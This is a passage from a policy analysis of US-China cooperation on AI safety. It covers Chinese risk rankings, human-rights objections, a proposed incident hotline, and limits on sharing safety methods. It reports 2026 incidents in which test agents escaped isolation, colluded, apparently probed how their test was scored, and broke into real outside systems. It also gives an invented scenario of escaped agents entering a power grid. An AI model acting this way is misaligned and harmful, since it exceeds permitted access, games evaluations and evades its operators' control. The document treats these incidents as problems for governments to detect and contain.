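CAICT, the state think tank that helps set China's AI standards, ranked AI risks in November 2025 by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots, because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarises the ranking, notes that CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

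Many Western researchers would also have called loss of control unlikely in the near term. The method's weakness is that it gives a danger low priority until the technology is mature, when there may be little time left to prepare. The ranking also came before models broke into real outside systems in 2026, the most serious behaviour the third framework describes. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. CAICT answers to a different ministry, so its ranking did not represent the whole government's view.

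CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When asked to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. A Chinese state body was thus testing for a danger that worries Western governments, and publishing results that embarrassed leading Chinese companies.

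Concordia AI follows Chinese practice more closely than almost anyone else publishing in English. In July it released the 2026 edition of its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*. It also runs a platform that monitors leading models from China and abroad for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. For each area, it combines tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards into a risk index, which rises when a model becomes more capable without becoming correspondingly safer.

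Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that results for the first quarter of 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no similar progress on loss of control. By August, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. That is worrying, but some of the rise may come from a change in scoring, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July. The index also covers foreign models, so an overall increase does not show that Chinese developers in particular had become careless.

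Concordia is based in Beijing and Singapore, and it needs the tolerance of the Chinese authorities and the cooperation of Chinese laboratories. It wrote a risk framework with one of these laboratories, the Shanghai AI Lab. It nevertheless criticises Chinese policy in its newsletters, for instance by pointing out that CAICT's report left out biological and chemical weapons. The newsletters are a good source on technical safety. They contain almost nothing on police surveillance, but that does not mean there is little to report.

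Chinese officials admit some of the gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works for the internet regulator, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

Chinese companies also publish less about how they would handle extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names a published risk framework for each of five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. One of the twelve, G42, is from the UAE, so an authoritarian government does not by itself stop a company from publishing such a policy.

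A published policy does not prove that a company is careful, and a company without one may still run good tests. There have been signs of more caution since those comparisons. Concordia reported in September and October 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether these steps follow a rule or were one-off decisions.

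### The human-rights objection

Some critics would oppose these talks even if Chinese laboratories were exemplary. Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation because she wanted Britain to work with allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", Chatham House reported. On this view, a government that uses AI against its own people should not help define its responsible use.

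Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, a largely Muslim region of western China, used a data platform that flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's detentions there might amount to crimes against humanity. When a democracy invites the Chinese government to a summit on safe AI, Chinese officials can present the invitation as approval, both to their own citizens and to foreign police forces that buy Chinese surveillance systems.

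A host that wants China's signature has a reason to remove language Beijing dislikes. The Seoul leaders' declaration referred to democratic values, and China did not sign it. China's published results from its first AI dialogue with Britain did not mention surveillance or censorship. Nobody outside the talks knows whether British officials raised either subject, but a reader of the official account would conclude that neither mattered.

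Foreign technical help with preventing dangerous outputs could also improve censorship, because developers use much the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent as to stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. The extra harm is probably small, because Chinese companies have had to censor their models since 2023 and already have plenty of practice.

Supporters of the talks can point out that Britain has engaged with China without staying silent on human rights. David Lammy, for example, raised both human rights and AI on the same visit to Beijing. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, says that AI developers and governments need to address the protection of human rights. China also already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so a place at an AI summit adds little to its prestige. These points only partly answer the objection,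 because Britain risks little by complaining and its complaints have not visibly changed Chinese policy.

### Agreeing for different reasons

A common reply is that states can accept the same narrow rule for different reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a draft list of human rights in the 1940s "on condition that no one asks us why".

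The reply is convincing for weapons. The British and Chinese governments each fear an attack on their own capital, and a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent satisfies both, whether its developer was concerned with human life or with the party's survival.

Loss of control is a harder case, because a government's reason for the rule affects what the rule means. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Chinese and British governments could both require a working off switch. But TC260's third framework lists refusing a user's instructions among the ways a model can go wrong, whereas Western developers train their models to refuse some instructions. If a police officer asked a model to compile a list of dissidents and it declined, a Chinese regulator might call that a loss of control, while a British one might call it a working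 safeguard.

The reply fails for political content because the two governments want opposite results. An agreement against "harmful information" would either require nothing or commit a democracy to helping with censorship.

So the reply supports rules that name a specific danger and specific conduct, but it offers little support for broad declarations on safe or ethical AI. It also doesn't fully answer the complaint about legitimacy, because even a narrow agreement gives a non-democratic government some recognition. That recognition would be easier to justify for a tested rule about biological weapons than for another general statement.

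### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known attempt to combine security talks with human rights is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe, signed on 1 August 1975. It was a political agreement rather than a treaty. The Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept the borders that had existed in Europe since the Second World War. Western governments would agree only if Moscow also accepted commitments on human rights.

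The negotiators sorted the subjects into what they called baskets. The first contained ten principles, including respect for borders, non-intervention and human rights, as well as military confidence-building measures such as three weeks' notice of large manoeuvres. The second covered trade, science and the environment. The third covered family reunions, travel, journalism and access to information.

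Because the conference worked by consensus, Western delegations could withhold agreement on borders until they had acceptable language on human contacts. Under the text, states must apply all ten principles equally and interpret each in light of the others, so Moscow could not formally invoke the principle on borders while disregarding the one on rights. The signatories also agreed to meet again and review what each had done.

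Critics at the time made an argument much like Truss's. The exiled Soviet writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called the agreement a betrayal of Eastern Europe, and Ronald Reagan, then preparing to run for president, said all Americans should be against it. They thought the West had given Moscow the borders it wanted in return for promises Moscow would break.

The Soviet government did break many of them. But Soviet newspapers had printed the text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents in Moscow founded a group to record violations. Similar groups formed elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the agreement in Charter 77, their January 1977 manifesto. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and the Moscow group dissolved in 1982, when most of its members were in prison, in internal exile or abroad. At the review meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, Western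 delegations raised the cases of imprisoned dissidents. Soviet diplomats answered that this violated the principle of non-intervention.

Scholars disagree about how much the Helsinki agreement contributed to the end of communist rule in Europe. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that it gave dissidents a standard their governments had publicly accepted, and helped to persuade reformers. The historian Sarah Snyder emphasises the network of activists and Western officials that grew up around it. Stephen Kotkin gives more weight to economic failure and the communist elites' loss of confidence, and considers organised dissent outside Poland too small to explain the collapse. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force to save the Eastern European governments also mattered a great deal, and it is hard to say how much Helsinki influenced him.

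The Helsinki agreement shows that signing an agreement with a repressive government does not necessarily strengthen that government. But the Soviet Union wanted recognition of its borders badly enough to make concessions, and no democracy has yet offered China anything comparable in talks on AI. The agreement's effect also depended on people inside the Soviet bloc who could use it, if only briefly. China has left much less room for such people. In 2015 alone, its police detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists.

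The review meetings may be the most useful part of the precedent for AI, because the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about human rights came with no procedure for asking any signatory, democratic or not, how it had used AI since.

### China's complaints about the West

Chinese officials reject the idea that democracies have earned the right to judge them. Chatham House noted that Xi's 2023 governance initiative opposed technological barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* reports that Appendix 3 of the third framework lists respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

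They can also point to Western surveillance. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former American contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' communications on a huge scale, with British help. Defenders of Western governments answer that courts, journalists and voters can restrain such programmes, and after the leaks Congress did limit the collection of Americans' phone records. That answer is weaker for Chinese citizens whose messages the agency collects, because they cannot vote in the United States and have few rights under its surveillance laws.

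Their complaint about who writes the rules is partly fair. An expert group at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, noted in November 2025 that only a few countries took part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the group, which included other foreign researchers, so this was not just Beijing's opinion. A Chinese developer has little reason to respect a threshold that American and British officials chose without consulting anyone in China. But Chinese officials attended the Seoul meeting where ministers agreed to work out such thresholds, and their government did not sign.

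## Warning each other about AI incidents

Two governments can warn each other about an accident without sharing values or trusting each other's laboratories. But they have to agree on the practical details beforehand, because they can't negotiate them during a crisis.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

Before the agreement, in June 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued for a hotline between the two countries. Bessent presented a proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

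Within a week, both governments announced that they had agreed to establish a channel. But on 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. The leaders had evidently agreed to have a channel but not on how it would work. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were due in the coming days. Neither government is known to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

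| What the governments must settle | Public answer so far |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Partial: Bessent says "serious" incidents |
| Who decides to send a warning | Either government, but no named office |
| Who receives it, and at what hours | None |
| What the message contains | None |
| How the receiver knows it is genuine | None |
| What the receiver does next | None, though Bessent has suggested discussing it |
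| What stays secret | None |

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that warnings should be prompt and the line should be direct, Sputnik reported. He did not say how soon a warning should come, and neither government has published the reporting deadlines that the Chinese side reportedly wants.

### What counts, and who has to speak up

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem of definition in 1971, when they signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Because this included unexplained incidents, a government had to report one before it knew the cause. Each side also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk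 of war, so a government that feared it was under attack had to tell the other side.

The US government now has a definition of an AI control incident, though it was written for companies. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the voluntary guidance, which three federal agencies published on 16 October 2026. An "SI control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. If an outsider hijacks an agent by feeding it hidden instructions, the agent's actions count as instructed under the guidance, so this would not normally be a control incident.

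That distinction makes sense for a laboratory reviewing its own tests, but a foreign victim cannot apply it. A Chinese power company can tell that something has broken into its network, but not whether an American agent went wrong on its own or a criminal tricked it.

A channel would work better with a definition based on effects. For example, the two governments could agree to report whenever an AI system run from one country enters a government or infrastructure network in the other without permission. This definition would not cover everything Bessent has mentioned. Brown reports that the September talks also dealt with non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats. A terrorist plot involving a chatbot may take weeks to develop, so it could have a separate definition and a longer deadline.

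The next decision is who may send a warning. The American and Soviet navies solved a version of this problem in 1972 with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after their ships had been shadowing each other at close range and some had collided. The agreement forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set rules for manoeuvring near them. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement worked fairly well, partly because the people exchanging complaints understood ships and could change how their crews behaved.

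The people who understand an AI incident usually work for a company. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord on super intelligence that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadlines. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents but is not a regulator.

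China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the oversight. Delo points out that many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Either government could promise prompt warnings in good faith and then fail to send one because nobody had told it about the incident.

### Who picks up, and what the message says

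During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about 12 hours to arrive and be translated. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for emergencies. It linked teleprinters, not the red telephones of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language, which avoided errors by hurried interpreters and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

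President Johnson and Premier Kosygin first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, Johnson told Kosygin that US aircraft were heading to the area to investigate. The Soviet fleet was nearby and might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

A hotline between leaders is too important to use for routine notices, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Duty officers staffed the centres day and night and exchanged notifications, such as warnings of missile tests, in standard formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents too.

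An AI channel probably needs both levels, with a duty desk that handles most incidents and alerts a leader to the few that look like the start of a war. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that one of the "real questions" about the US-China channel is "who sits at each end" (The Straits Times). The trade negotiators who run the AI dialogue are not an obvious choice, because the desk needs staff who can read server logs at any hour.

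A warning must also reach the right people within a country. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks ahead. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. An AI warning could fail in the same way if it sat in a trade official's inbox over a weekend.

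A standard form would help, since a tired duty officer can complete and translate one in minutes. For an escaped agent, it could ask:

- when the incident began and which systems it affected;
- whether the agent is still running;
- which server addresses and accounts it has used, so that the other side can find it;
- what the sender does not yet know;
- whom to contact with questions, and when to expect the next update.

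None of this reveals how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The receiver must also know that the message is real. In 1963 each side prepared the encryption tapes for its own messages and sent them to the other through its embassy, so an outsider could not forge a message without stealing a tape. Modern encryption makes it easier to prove that a message is real. This proof is more necessary now that anyone can use AI to imitate a minister's voice convincingly, and a telephone call alone would be a poor way to report that an AI system was out of control.

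### After the warning arrives

The 1971 agreement put most of the burden on the government whose weapon was involved, which had to make every effort to disable or destroy the weapon before it did damage. Both governments promised to act in ways that reduced the chance of misunderstanding, and either could ask for information. The agreement did not require a government to hold its fire after receiving a warning, and neither government would have accepted such a requirement.

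An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. The sender would stop the agent and confirm that it had done so. The receiver would acknowledge the message within, say, 15 minutes, protect its systems and check the sender's account before retaliating. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has mentioned protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents as a possible topic for future talks.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A useful warning may reveal a flaw in software that both countries use, and the receiver's intelligence services could exploit the flaw elsewhere. A victim that describes what it saw also reveals what it can detect. The company involved also has reasons to stay quiet, including lawsuits, its share price and its competitors. If it expects its report to reach Beijing and then the press, it may delay the report until its lawyers are sure of every detail.

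The navies dealt with a similar problem by holding their annual reviews in private, which made it easier for officers to discuss mistakes. The two governments could agree not to publish a warning for a fixed period and to use its technical details only for defence. It would be easy to check whether a warning had been published but nearly impossible to check how the details had been used, so senders would probably leave out any details whose misuse could seriously harm them.

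### Calls that went unanswered

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach Chinese officials, but about 12 hours passed before one met him. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In 1998, the two countries had agreed on a hotline between their presidents and their militaries had signed a maritime safety agreement, but neither produced a quick answer.

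In 2008 the two countries also opened a telephone link between their defence ministries. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

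One common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the party leadership has decided what to say. This fits the 2001 collision well, since it happened on a Sunday and the foreign ministry depended on the military for its facts. Another is that Beijing refuses calls to show displeasure, which is close to what the defence ministry said in 2023. China also suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed at Biden and Xi's summit in November 2023 to resume the defence policy talks (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

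The third explanation is strategic. Some Chinese analysts argue that a reliable hotline would make American patrols near China's coast safer, and so encourage more of them. On this view, uncertainty about how China will react helps keep American ships and aircraft away.

The strategic explanation matters least for AI. Washington wants to patrol near China, but it doesn't want an American company's agent to break into a Chinese network, so Beijing would not deter anything by ignoring a call. The other two explanations still apply. An official who cannot discuss a collision without permission probably can't discuss a runaway agent either. The simplest remedy is a rule that always allows a duty officer to reply "received", which commits nobody to anything.

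Protecting the line from unrelated disputes is harder. A channel within the trade talks could stop working if the trade truce lapses in January. Beijing has cut military contacts before, so a line run by the armed forces might not be safer. A separate civilian desk with daily test messages might last longer, and a missed test would at least reveal a problem before a crisis.

China is sometimes willing to talk. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. They were easier than a call on the day of a collision because nothing had happened yet that either side had to answer for.

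### An escaped agent, hour by hour

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a conflict. Events in 2026 provide most of the material for such a scenario.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying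 to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

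The incident below and the times within the first day are invented. Suppose an American company is testing hacking agents on a Friday night, and some of them reach the network of a Chinese power company.

- Hour 0 (10 p.m. Friday in California, 1 p.m. Saturday in Beijing): The agents leave the test environment through a gap that its designers missed. Nobody in the United States notices.
- Hour 5 (6 p.m. Saturday in Beijing): Engineers at the power company see a stranger using an administrator's password. The traffic comes from rented servers in the United States.
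- Hour 9 (10 p.m. Saturday in Beijing): The company tells the authorities. Their analysts find dozens of accounts working together at high speed, with no demand for money. It looks like a foreign military preparing to cut off the electricity.
- Hour 12 (1 a.m. Sunday in Beijing, 1 p.m. Saturday in Washington): Chinese officials must decide whether to ask Washington about it or prepare a response. If they have a working line, they send the server addresses and times. The American duty officer acknowledges the message but knows nothing about the incident, and starts calling cloud providers and AI companies.
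- Hour 18 (4 p.m. Saturday in California): A cloud provider traces the servers to the developer, whose staff confirm that the agents are theirs and shut them down.
- Hour 20 (9 a.m. Sunday in Beijing): Washington explains what happened and lists the accounts the agents created, so that the Chinese engineers can close them.

If there were no line and the case moved at the pace of the Hugging Face attack, the victim would go public on day 5 and the developer would recognise its own agents on day 9. The US government might hear even later, since no federal law requires the company to tell it. By then, Chinese officials would have had more than a week to conclude that the United States had attacked them.

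The real delay could be shorter. Developers have had reason to watch their agents more closely since July, and in September OpenAI disclosed a smaller escape within about five days. The delay could also be longer, because a Chinese power company would find it much harder than Hugging Face to get an American laboratory's attention on a weekend.

In this case, the most useful message is a question from the victim. Bessent has described the channel mainly as a way to send warnings, which assumes that the government where an incident began knows about it first. That assumption can also fail when an incident begins in China. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, so an American company was in a position to notice before Beijing did. The September texts refer only to a "communication channel", which leaves room for questions as well as warnings.

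Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument about the OpenAI incidents in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline "a step in the right direction" and cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. The scenario supports both points, because the hotline saves a week only if the Chinese officials think the intrusion is worth a call and then wait for an answer.

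### Abuse and disbelief

A government could use the channel to lie, for example by breaking into a rival's power grid on purpose and, if caught, blaming a runaway agent. The Hugging Face attack makes this excuse more believable than it was a year ago. But a state can make the same excuse at a press conference, so the channel adds little to the danger. The channel may make the lie harder to sustain, because the other government can immediately ask for logs, the developer's name and proof that the intrusion has stopped.

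False questions are a subtler problem. A government could invent an incident to learn how quickly its rival can trace a server, or ask so often that the rival's duty officers stop taking its questions seriously. Requiring each question to include technical evidence would discourage this.

Honest warnings may also meet disbelief. The day before the balloon was shot down, China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. American officials rejected this and called it a surveillance balloon, but some later came to think the wind really had pushed it off its planned route. The Chinese statement was apparently false about the balloon's purpose but true about its path, and few people in Washington were inclined to separate the two claims.

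Aumann's point about promises applies here, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both call the intrusion an accident. A warning is more convincing if the receiver can check it. In the power company example, Washington gives Beijing a list of accounts the agents created. Chinese engineers can compare it with their own records, find any accounts they had missed and watch whether the activity stops. A military planning to use those accounts later would be reluctant to hand over a complete list. But it could give up some and keep others, so a correct list would make the American explanation more likely without proving it.

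A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is much more credible than an explanation afterwards, because a guilty government would have no reason to send it. Such a warning depends on the developer noticing the incident first and telling its government within hours, which did not happen in the Hugging Face case.

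## Sharing safety methods without giving away capabilities

A government can report an AI incident without explaining how the model works. Helping another country prevent the next incident usually requires sharing more, because that country's engineers need to know how to test or train a model safely. The same knowledge can make a model more capable or reveal how its developer built it.

Training is the clearest example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give higher-rated ones. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous advice, but also more useful to customers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, points out that RLHF can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Developers can also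 use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into what happens inside a model has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

Better safety methods may also indirectly encourage a country to deploy AI faster, because an army is more likely to use a model it can rely on.

The usual reply is that Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. The reply is strongest for methods that are already public. OpenAI described its version of RLHF in a paper in 2022, so withholding the basic idea from Chinese officials would achieve nothing. Governments still have to decide whether to share the unpublished refinements.

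### Four risks and four kinds of exchange

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks for a government to check before it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
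- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a hostile participant a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to verification, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that rivals can work together more easily on the first two. The table applies the same criteria to narrower examples. Its ratings for test results and training methods extend the paper's reasoning, since the paper does not assess either separately.

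| | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Low | Low if they only check facts both sides know | Medium, especially about chips and data centres | Medium: a hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Evaluation protocols | Low | Low | Low if they stay general | Low, but a state may push standards that favour its companies |
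| Dangerous-capability test results | Low | High if they show how testers got the result | High | Depends on access to the model |
| Methods for training obedient models | High | High | Medium | Low for a written method, higher for shared data or code |

Verification tools are well suited to sharing because they confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, without improving the model. But designing them may require detailed knowledge of each country's chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

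An evaluation protocol sets out when to test a model, who sees the result and what happens if the model crosses a threshold. Most of it is existing knowledge written down, so sharing it reveals few secrets and doesn't teach a competent laboratory much about testing. The main benefit is that two countries can compare their results.

Test results are more sensitive because testers try to get the best performance they can out of a model, and their techniques can be useful to developers too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival might also learn from a detailed report on a biological weapons test which step the model got wrong and how much the testers know about such weapons.

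Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would be safe, but it would do little about the dangers that led the two governments to talk. As a compromise, rivals could share only a verdict, for example that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, and keep the prompts and transcripts secret.

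Training methods look worst in the table, but Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation and deliberately leave out the specific benefits in each area. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from escaping human control, keeping it secret would leave Americans exposed to a Chinese model that lacked it. The four criteria can rank exchanges by risk, but a government also needs to estimate the benefits to decide which exchanges are worthwhile.

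### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Choosing a topic also depends on what both sides want to discuss. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025), an Oxford study, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. It set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

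The academic version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), compares the documents by the risks they describe and the solutions they propose. The overlaps include concern about unreliable systems and lack of transparency, and support for involving many groups in governance.

From this comparison, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different topics for different participants:

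- Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
- Industry groups should involve Chinese companies in work on content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from.
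- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer approaches to safety.

Shared vocabulary only roughly indicates shared priorities. For example, a count of topics would not show that China's guidance on weapons is voluntary while its rules on political content are binding. The study dates from January 2025, before the second and third versions of China's safety framework, so it probably understates the current overlap on loss of control.

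Cooperation can be risky even where there is common ground. The study's first recommendation includes dangerous-capability tests, which are among the riskiest things to share under the criteria in Bucknall's paper. Siddiqui was a lead author of both. The two positions are compatible if officials discuss which dangers to test for and how to respond to a bad result, but don't share the tests themselves.

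### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

A rival can also learn from a test result how close the race is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, it has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

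When both teams know both skill levels, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it were more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. At the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's risk of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

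In the model, the risk is lowest when teams are completely ignorant, but real laboratories know a good deal about their own systems and must choose between keeping that knowledge private and sharing it. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, using the paper's formulas. When skill has an importance of 1, the largest possible difference in skill counts as much as dropping every precaution. At an importance of 2, it counts twice as much.

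| Enmity | Importance of skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 1 | 56% | 42% |
| Maximum | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| Half | 2 | 19% | 23% |

Disclosure makes things worse in the last two rows but helps in the second, where a leader that can see it is well ahead has less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues would likewise encourage teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep their knowledge private when enmity is high or skill matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

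The numbers are based on the assumption that disclosure reveals skill exactly, but real test scores are much less precise. Outsiders already publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, so exchanging scores for released models would reveal little. Exchanging scores for unreleased models could reveal more. If Washington learned that an unreleased Chinese model had almost caught up, American companies might shorten their own testing.

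One reason to treat methods and scores separately is that two governments can explain how they check whether a model's safeguards work without revealing how capable their newest model is.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear it.

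Washington also shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and the United States kept its codes and warhead details secret. It had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed millions of Americans. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it is unclear how much American help contributed.

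China asked for the same help about 20 years later, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982 and brought back a Chinese request for help with the locks. The US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

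That reading of the treaty looks strained. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear countries make them. A lock is not itself a nuclear weapon, and China already had nuclear weapons, having tested its first in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

There were better reasons for caution. By the 1980s, American engineers had built the more advanced locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them could have revealed more about its design. RAND emphasises the lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese experts. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

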